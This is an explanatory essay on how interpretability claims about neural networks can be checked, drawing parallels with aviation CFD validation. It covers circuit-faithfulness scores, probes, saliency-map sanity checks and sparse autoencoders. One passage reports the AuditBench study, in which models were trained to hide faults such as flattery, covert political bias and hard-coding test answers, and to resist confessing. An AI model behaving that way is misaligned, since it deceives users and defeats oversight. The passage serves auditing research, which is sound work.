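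The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains what counts as reliable in its guidance on this rule, *Proof of Structure* (2014). Standard formulas can be reliable where loads follow well-defined paths through a structure. For complex structures, the FAA considers computer models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. A new kind of structure normally needs new strength tests. If a structure resembles one already tested, the manufacturer can usually combine the old tests with a few new ones, and if it is nearly identical, the old tests may be enough. When a test and the analysis disagree, the FAA expects the manufacturer to find out why, even if the part didn't break.

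Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads* requires manufacturers to validate their methods of calculating loads with in-flight measurements, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

The FAA has also drafted guidance on using CFD in place of some flight tests. The draft would amend the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* for companies that modify the outside of an approved aircraft, for instance by adding an antenna housing. Such a change can disturb the air and make the aircraft vibrate at high speed. The FAA previously held that only a flight test up to the maximum demonstrated diving speed could rule this out. Under the draft, a company could use CFD to show that its modification doesn't invalidate the original test, although it should still fly the aircraft up to its normal operating limit.

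The company would first have to validate the CFD for this use, on test cases agreed with the FAA in advance. The FAA prefers flight data for the comparison but may accept suitable wind-tunnel data. The data should come from a similar modification in a similar place, at speeds up to the diving speed.

If the modified aircraft has no significant shock waves or flow separation, the company should also compare the CFD with measurements of a configuration that does. A code that correctly predicts smooth flow over one aircraft might predict smooth flow over every aircraft, and so be wrong about one that shakes.

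## What an interpretability claim can be checked against

An interpretability tool can compute exactly what it is defined to compute and still produce a false description of the network, so verification and validation are separate checks, as they are in simulation. Researchers validate against several referents and disagree about what a match with any of them proves.

### Checking the tool

Verification usually has a definite answer. For example, a program might be meant to measure how much each input contributes to an output by setting that input to zero. A researcher can test it on a formula simple enough to work out by hand, such as 2*a* + 3*b* with *a* = 4 and *b* = 5. The output is 23, and it falls by 8 when *a* is set to zero and by 15 when *b* is. If the program returns contributions other than 8 and 15, it contains a mistake.

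Such checks matter when researchers move an analysis from one program to another. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the sets of components and connections in a network that researchers believe produce particular behaviours. Some came from InterpBench, a collection of small networks whose circuits are known. InterpBench's software keeps or removes whole components, whereas Geng and colleagues' software keeps or removes single connections. Copying only the connections that InterpBench lists could have left out some of what the original software preserves, so the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component. They used a converted circuit only if it gave the same outputs as the original.

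This check shows that the new program runs the circuit correctly, but it can't show whether a circuit found in another network is the one that network uses.

### Changing the network and observing the output

A researcher can test the claim that a component matters for an answer by disabling the component and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the component's activations is not enough, because a probe can show that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

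To test a whole circuit, researchers leave it running and replace the signals that would normally reach it from the rest of the network. There are three common replacements:

- Resampling uses signals recorded at the same place while the network was reading a different prompt.
- Mean replacement uses the average signal over many prompts.
- Zero replacement uses zeros.

The researchers then compare the circuit's output with that of the intact network. Geng and colleagues mainly use this score:

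$$F = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *p*ₘ is the set of probabilities the intact network gives to the possible answers to prompt *x*, and *p*ₛ is the set the circuit gives. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. 𝔼 is the average over prompts. A higher *F* means a more faithful circuit.

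This test can give a wrong result because the replacement signals change the conditions in which the circuit works. For example, a component might respond only when its total input exceeds 10. In the intact network, a steady background signal supplies 8 and a particular word supplies 4, so the component responds to the word. If a researcher sets the background signal to zero, the total is only 4, and the component seems unrelated to the word.

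Geng and colleagues tested how much this matters. They ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on four tasks in ordinary language models, such as predicting which name completes a sentence. They compared pairs of circuits that had the same size, task and method. They calculated *F* for each circuit on 100 prompts, then counted how often it gave the intact network's answer on 100 others. For one task, completing a year, they counted correct answers instead. With resampling, the circuit with the higher *F* had the lower count in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

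Most of these reversals were mild. The circuit with the higher *F* lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. But the choice of replacement can make a large difference. For the year task, Geng and colleagues also made and compared altered copies of a published circuit. The worse of two copies had the higher *F* in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zeros. In the reversals with zeros, the average loss was about 25 percentage points.

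Some reversals occur because *F* and the count of matching answers measure different things, not because the score fails. Suppose the intact network gives one answer a probability of 51% and its rival 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a higher *F* than one that gives them 90% and 10%, because its probabilities are closer to the network's, but only the second circuit chooses the same answer as the network. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this. Their count also comes from running the circuits with resampled signals, so they were comparing one intervention with another, not with a neutral measurement of the network.

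They did find direct evidence that the replacement signals cause some of the reversals. They selected 100 pairs in which the reversal persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the intact network's signals while leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration gave the better circuit the higher *F*. Because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, this shows that the replacement signals can cause a reversal, but not how often those signals are the main cause.

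### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the network will do with inputs they didn't use to produce it. As with turbulence models, an explanation that fits the data used to produce it may not fit other data.

Geng and colleagues searched for restorations that corrected the ranking on one set of 100 prompts, then tested them on another 100. When they restored about 80% of the groups of signals, they found a restoration that worked for 92 pairs, and all 92 also worked on the new prompts. When they restored about 5%, they found one for 72 pairs, but only 60 of those worked on the new prompts. The other 12, one in six, had fitted only the prompts used in the search.

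The new prompts were of the same kind as the old ones. Predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar inputs is harder, but that is also where predictions would be most useful. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. They used two methods, both based on internal variables that play a causal role in the model's behaviour. One checks whether the model has computed those variables correctly, and the other uses their values to predict whether the answer will be right. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

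A wrong explanation can still make correct predictions. The network that sorts film reviews might count harsh words, or it might recognise the reviewer's overall opinion. If these two explanations predict the same result for 95 of 100 new reviews, either would get those 95 right even if the other were true. Only the other five reviews, such as warm ones that contain several harsh words, can distinguish between them, so researchers have to look for such reviews or write them.

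### Planting a mechanism

Researchers have no answer key for the mechanisms in an ordinary network, but they can build networks with a mechanism they have chosen. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a network. InterpBench's networks are partly artificial and implement circuits that its designers specified. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 84 such circuits, with 163 notes on what individual components do. The paper uses the benchmark to test AI agents that form a hypothesis about each component and check it with interventions. The agents produced useful explanations, but none of the four language models behind them was best at everything.

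Some errors are easy to see when a mechanism has been planted. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench circuits, swapped some of their connections for others, and compared the altered circuits with the originals. In one network, the planted circuit gave the intact network's answer 99.9% of the time. But with zero replacement, *F* ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. The circuit it ranked higher was worse by 61 points on average, so it must usually have been the altered one. With resampling, *F* ranked the worse circuit higher in only 1.1% of the comparisons.

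Results from planted mechanisms may not carry over to ordinary networks. Among pairs of circuits found by the automatic methods, *F* with resampling gave the worse one the better score in 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench's artificial networks and 18.0% in the ordinary language models. Testing the score only in InterpBench would therefore have understated its error rate in the ordinary models, though differences in the tasks and circuits may explain part of the gap.

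Even a planted mechanism may not be the only correct answer. In another InterpBench network, the planted circuit gave the intact network's answer 97.8% of the time. One automatic method found 30 different circuits of the same size, which averaged 100.0%. None of them can have been exactly the planted circuit, because a single score of 97.8% would have lowered the average to 99.9%. The converted version of the planted circuit includes every outgoing connection of its components, some of which may do nothing, so the 30 circuits may share its important parts. Still, marking them wrong for not matching the planted circuit would be a poor measure of how well they reproduce the network's behaviour.

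### Finding a planted fault

Interpretability can also be judged by whether it helps someone do a job. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden faults for an auditor to find. There were 14 faults, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained four models with each fault, combining two ways of instilling it (example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour) with two ways of training the model not to confess.

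The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the fault, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent did this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text, which requires no access to the model's internal values.

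With interpretability tools, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, but fell by nearly 4 points on models with the stronger training. One hidden fault was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In the first group of models, the agent found this fault in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it components related to AI governance. With two of the tools that only prompt the model, it found the fault in 15 of 16.

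An audit tests the tool and the auditor together, so a failure doesn't show that the tool's output was wrong. For example, some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed components related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the fault. A successful audit doesn't show that anyone has understood the mechanism either, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had trained into each model but not how the model's internal values produced it.

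Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerged in ordinary training might be more spread out. Their models also kept any faults they had before the planting, so an agent could report a real fault and get no credit for it.

Success in an audit measures usefulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness, plausibility to people and faithfulness as three separate qualities. A method can do better on plausibility and worse on faithfulness, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found with *ERASER*, a benchmark in which people marked the parts of each text that supported the right answer. For film reviews, they compared two ways of scoring words. One used the network's attention weights, which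 govern how much it draws on each word. The other was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The attention weights agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 out of a possible 1. But removing the words that LIME scored highest reduced the network's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for the attention weights.

### Three measures that disagree

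That fall in confidence is one of two measures of faithfulness that DeYoung and colleagues proposed. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to its chosen answer for a text *x*, and let *r* be the words that an explanation selects. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when someone removes the selected words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x\setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is the fall when someone removes everything else:

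$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because the network relied on the selected words, and low on sufficiency, because those words are enough without the rest.

A third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every word a number. It treats the numbers as predictions of how much the probability will fall when someone changes the text:

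$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\!\left[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\right]$$

*I* is a change to the input, *φ* is the list of numbers, and *φ*ᵀ*I* is the predicted fall for that change. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses an input with four features, but a made-up review is enough to show how this happens.

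The review reads "A film about a dreadful war that bored me", and the network classifies it as unfavourable with a probability of 0.90. Removing "dreadful" lowers the probability only to 0.85, because the word describes the war, while removing "bored" lowers it to 0.40. But "dreadful" alone gives 0.80, since it then looks like a verdict on the film, and "bored" alone gives 0.60. Three explanations, A, B and C, each assign a number to both words. For the first two measures, the word selected under each explanation is the one with the higher number. For infidelity, one of the two words is removed, with an equal probability for each.

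| Explanation | "dreadful" | "bored" | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.081 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A's infidelity is the average of (0.30 − 0.05)² and (0.20 − 0.50)². A scores better than B on sufficiency and infidelity but worse on comprehensiveness. A also scores better than C on sufficiency, but worse on infidelity.

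Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three measures define different quantities. If so, more careful measurement need not bring them closer together. A list of selected words doesn't show whether the network needed those words or whether they would have been enough. In the example, "bored" is the better choice for a word the network needed, and "dreadful" is the better choice for a word that would have been enough. On this view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the network is accurate, so someone has to decide what the claim is before choosing a measure. Shanklin and colleagues recommend basing that decision on what the explanation is for.

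All three measures also depend on how the network reacts to damaged text, such as "A film about a dreadful war that me". *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that this is easy to exploit. Its procedure for raising the scores includes a detector for the kind of input the network is receiving. On a set of articles about medical trials, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, while the network's score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. It also raised the comprehensiveness of randomly picked words, which explain nothing, from 0.05 to 0.65.

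### Requiring interventions the network was trained to handle

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose a definition that rules out tests on unfamiliar damaged inputs. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that it correctly predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions:

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

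Here *ℓ* is the score the network gives to an output *y* before turning its scores into probabilities. Δ*ℓ* is how much the intervention changes that score, Δ̂*ℓ* is the change the explanation predicts, and *ξ* is a tolerance. If an explanation predicts that hiding a word will lower the score by 2.0 and it actually falls by 1.8, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.3.

The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the network for those interventions. Most language models were never trained on text with missing words, so their response to it may be weak evidence of how they handle normal text. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to fill in words replaced by a special mask symbol. When someone later masks a word to see how much it mattered, the model is processing a kind of input it was trained on.

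Validity resembles the engineers' rule that a validation holds only for the conditions it covered. It also requires more than realistic signals. Geng and colleagues selected 50 reversals from tests with resampling, and in 49 of them, restoring some of the intact network's signals corrected the ranking. The replacement signals came from real prompts, but the network would never have received them in that combination.

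The definition doesn't guarantee that different measures will agree. In the film review example, the three measures would have disagreed even if the numbers had come from a network trained with masks. Most existing networks also can't meet the validity condition without further training, which might change the mechanism the researcher wanted to explain.

The agreement condition can also hold by construction. Steerling-8B calculates each output score as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder, so the contributions predict exactly how the score changes when someone changes one of them. Checking this is closer to verification than to validation. It doesn't show whether the labels are right, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. They treat the accuracy of the labels and the share of the output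 that the concepts account for as separate conditions. They are describing their own company's model, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

### Where the parallel with engineering fails

In some ways, a neural network is much easier to test than a wing. Researchers can rerun it on exactly the same input, record every internal value and change any of them, whereas they can't remove a single eddy from the air over a wing. In the ASME calculation, the uncertainties from instruments and inputs therefore almost vanish. The main remaining uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of possible prompts. If a circuit gives the right answer to 90 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

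The difficulty is deciding what to measure. Everyone agrees on the definition of lift, and a code and a wind tunnel both produce a value for it. The arithmetic inside a network is known exactly, but an explanation of it is a much shorter description, and there is often no agreed equation or quantity that the explanation has to match. A RANS code also simplifies the flow, but it predicts an average speed that an experimenter can measure.

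Even a question as simple as whether two networks use the same circuit may have no single answer. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to choose the next step in short logical proofs. One network could use all its weights, and another had to keep 75% of them at zero. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections between components, the two networks' circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. When they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads, which are components that move information between words, the overlap was high. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random.

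Suppose the same 40 heads tie for ten places in both networks. If the software always takes the first ten on its list, it will pick the same ten for both networks. If it draws ten at random for each network, the two sets will share 2.5 heads on average. The overlap then depends on the tie-breaking rule and is not evidence about the networks.

A narrower claim can have a clear test. In one of the networks with many weights at zero, Sheng and Fu found components that belonged to the circuit for proofs with several rules but not to the circuits for the individual rules. If these components help to combine rules, disabling them should mainly affect proofs with several rules. Disabling them made the network less accurate on those proofs, but it did nearly as well as before on proofs with one rule.

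The purpose of an explanation can also narrow what it has to match, though not always to a single quantity. Shanklin and colleagues discuss US lenders, who have to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Under this guidance, the lender can, for example, choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

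A lender rejects an applicant who scores 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. Applicants who barely passed average 45 and 50, so compared with them, the main reason for the rejection is income, with a gap of 25 points against 20. All applicants average 25 and 45, so compared with them, the main reason is credit history, with a gap of 15 points against 5. Both reasons accurately describe the same scores, and nobody can check either one without knowing which group the lender used for comparison.

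## When interpretability methods agree and are wrong together

Interpretability methods can share a mistaken assumption, just as airflow codes can share a turbulence model. Even in a network small enough to work through by hand, two methods can identify the same unit as important when the network doesn't use it.

### A unit that nothing reads

The network sorts film reviews. Unit A counts the harsh words in a review. Unit B holds a simplified copy of A, which is 1 if A is above zero and 0 otherwise. The network then calculates

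$$\text{score} = 2A + 0\times B - 1$$

and classifies the review as unfavourable if the score is positive. The formula multiplies B by zero, so B has no effect on the result.

Suppose a researcher has recorded the activations but hasn't looked at the weights. She wants to know which unit the network uses to tell whether a review contains a harsh word, and she has four reviews:

| Contains a harsh word | A | B | Score |
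|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | 3 | 1 | 5 |

She looks for the unit that correlates best with the property in the left-hand column. B's correlation is 1, while A's is only about 0.82 because A also varies with the number of harsh words. She then trains a linear probe on both units. The only linear formula that fits all four reviews exactly gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0, so both methods locate the feature in B.

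But when she sets B to zero, all four scores stay the same. When she sets A to zero, every score becomes −1 and the network classifies all the reviews as favourable.

Both methods correctly show that B carries the information, but it is a mistake to infer that the network uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises this objection against sparse autoencoders as well as probes. Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations, whether or not later layers depend on them. A sparse autoencoder trained on this network would have to reproduce B's values, so it could easily point to B as well.

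Removing a unit can also mislead. If the score were 2 × max(A, B) − 1, removing B would change nothing, because A is always at least as large. Removing A while keeping B's recorded values would leave every classification the same, because B would then determine the score. The researcher would have to remove both units to see that they matter. A change in the output is therefore stronger evidence that a unit matters than no change is evidence that it doesn't.

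Something similar happens in real networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. These networks keep a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the picture. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens did not change the networks' answers. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens did change the answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

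Two probes can also agree when both are detecting something other than what they were meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to find grammatical categories in a language model but may only be recognising individual words. A second probe trained on the same words could have the same fault.

The distinction matters for lie detection. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies models instructed to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. Earlier work found that linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three cases, most accurately around layer 14 of one model and layer 21 of another. The answer is easiest to read around those layers, but the models may not use the information there to produce it.

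### Saliency maps that barely depended on the network

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several ways of making such maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and made new maps at each stage. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones.

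The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed. The plain gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM uses gradients in one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same, and so did Guided GradCAM's.

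The two methods that failed, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, are closely related, because Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Someone who compared their results might have mistaken their agreement for independent support.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from the failing methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a neural network. People tend to find outlines of the main object convincing, so they would have agreed with the maps for a reason unrelated to the network.

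For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the correlation between the old and new pixel values, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

### Why the maps converge

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same weakness in a larger family of methods. These methods start with the output for one class, such as "cat", and pass a relevance score back through the layers using a special rule. Of the methods they tested in this family, only DeepLIFT was sensitive to the weights of the later layers.

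Several of the rules pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices pushes almost any starting point towards the same direction. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a network has two pixels and two classes, and that every layer multiplies by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.4\\ 0.2 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

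The explanation for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the one for "dog" as (0, 1):

| Layers passed | "Cat" map | "Dog" map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) |

After ten layers, both maps give the first pixel twice the relevance of the second. In general, the product *C* of all the matrices approaches a form in which, for any starting vector *v*,

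$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^{\top}v) = \lambda c$$

Here *c* and *γ* are fixed vectors and *λ* is a number. The choice of class affects only *λ*, which scales the whole map, and software usually removes that scale before displaying the map. On a standard image network, one of these methods gave almost identical maps for a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too, as their theory predicted. This was a good test of the explanation because it changed the supposed cause.

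Sixt and colleagues suggest three reasons others hadn't noticed the fault. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so users can blame a strange map on the network. Standard test pictures usually contain only one kind of object, so a method that can't tell classes apart still highlights the right thing. Finally, some applications may not need the later layers. For example, local details in a brain scan can be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Comparing more of these methods on standard test pictures would not have exposed the fault.

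They also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' software, which shows that the program that tests a method needs verification too. The bug had made guided backpropagation's maps stay identical even when early layers were random. The main finding still held, because the maps stayed the same in their own tests when they randomised the last layer.

Later papers dispute how much the randomisation test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task. When networks were trained to classify only one object in pictures that contained more than one, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. Both defences support a narrower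 use of the maps, but a map that looks the same for "cat" and "dog" still can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders, which they often judge by automatic interpretability scores. A language model is given passages that activate a component and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the component will be active. A high score means the description fits.

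Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

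In a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The scores therefore do reflect a readable pattern in the activations, but that pattern may come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Even a random network can preserve the difference between "river" and "bank", and a component that is active only on "river" is easy to describe.

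A more specific measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. In the trained network, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract features, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated the two better in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

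Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and made parts of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of directions. In their most successful baseline, training could turn each direction only a limited way from its random starting point. These are the results they report for this baseline and for ordinary autoencoders:

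| Test | Near-random directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations (share of variation explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from one component | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The near-random autoencoder would have scored almost as well as the trained one on four tests. If each test gives nearly the same result whether or not the directions are meaningful, passing all four is little evidence that they are.

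The last test is troubling because it involves an intervention. For example, the researchers transfer values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Success shows that researchers can edit the model with these components, but not that the model normally uses them. The autoencoders had 73,728 directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions, so even random directions can be combined to describe many changes.

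The "near-random" directions still had some room to learn, because the limit allowed each one to turn by up to about 37 degrees. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

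They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check the autoencoders' answers. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs tested explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct the activations well without finding the right features.

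Autoencoders of the same design can also disagree with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random starting points. In one case, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features appeared in both. If there were one complete list of the features the model uses, at least one autoencoder would have missed much of it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. The shared 30% are not necessarily correct either, since both autoencoders had the same training objective.

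### Agreement used as a score

Some researchers have judged explanations by how well they agree with each other. In 2019, Jain and Wallace criticised explanations based on attention weights, partly because ranking words by attention correlated weakly with the rankings from other methods. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention-based explanations.

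Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested this practice. They applied five attribution methods and an attention-based one to two kinds of language network, using 500 examples from each of five data sets. To compare two rankings of the words in a text, they used Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

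Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. The average between the five attribution methods was 0.27, excluding pairs of closely related methods. If there are no ties, this means two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average was only 0.11 for the more complex of the two networks. The average between attention and the other methods was 0.17.

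The pairs that Neely and colleagues left out show the problem with using agreement as a score. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP use closely related calculations. For the simpler network on one set of film reviews, their correlation was 0.97, while LIME's correlation with each was about 0.50. Scoring each method by its average agreement with the other two would give integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP about 0.73 each and LIME about 0.50, so LIME would come last even if it were the most faithful of the three.

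Neely and colleagues also argue that low agreement does not necessarily mean most methods are wrong, since several rankings may describe different aspects of the network equally well. They recommend testing each method's properties instead of measuring agreement, unless the correct ranking is known. They still consider agreement useful for checking whether one method can replace another.

In practice, people often have to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and whether each one counted for or against the result. Almost all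 thought the numerical values from different methods could not be compared directly.

One of the measures that Krishna and colleagues based on these interviews is the overlap between two lists of the *k* most important features:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features on both lists}}{k}$$

This number needs a baseline. If a model has ten features and each list contains five, two random lists will score 0.5 on average, so an overlap of three out of five would be barely better than chance.

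Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods across four data sets and several types of model, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Later attempts to use agreement

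According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), many apparent failures of explanation methods come from an unstated choice, such as what to put in place of a missing feature. Two methods that make different choices may each be right about a different quantity. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which such choices matter less and the explanations agree. This is a sensible use of agreement because it shows users where they can ignore the difference between two definitions, though it doesn't show that either definition suits their question.

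*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets between models that gave equivalent predictions. It found that the type of model was the main cause of differences in their explanations. So if ten models of the same type give the same explanation, they may agree partly because they are the same type.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) relies more on agreement. Its system generates many explanations from different starting templates, hiding different features each time, and language models then extract the majority view. The paper argues that mistakes become rarer as the set grows, because the explanations are independent. But they all come from the same procedure, so they could share an error, and the effective number of explanations could be much smaller than the actual number. The paper also finds that the majority view eventually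 stops changing as more explanations are added, but this would happen whether the majority was right or wrong.

### The case for common themes

Lee, Liu and colleagues see more value in agreement. Their 2026 position paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argues that people could learn more about a model from interpretability than from its test scores if interpretability claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They expect explanations that remain stable under changes to be generally faithful, and think such explanations should reveal common themes even when the methods differ.

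If several explanations accurately describe the same mechanism, they should have something in common, so a common theme is some evidence that they are accurate. But, as with airflow codes, this evidence is weak if a shared assumption would lead unfaithful explanations to the same theme.

Lee and colleagues don't treat reproducibility as enough. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine Spanish word. It could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or simply "male". Both accounts fit all the training texts, so several methods applied to those texts could all support the wrong one. Researchers need new cases where the two accounts make different predictions, such as a man who isn't a doctor.

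They also rate four families of methods against their three standards. Probing meets the reproducibility standard but only "maybe" meets the other two, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and none meets all three. Their argument is therefore mostly about what better methods could achieve.

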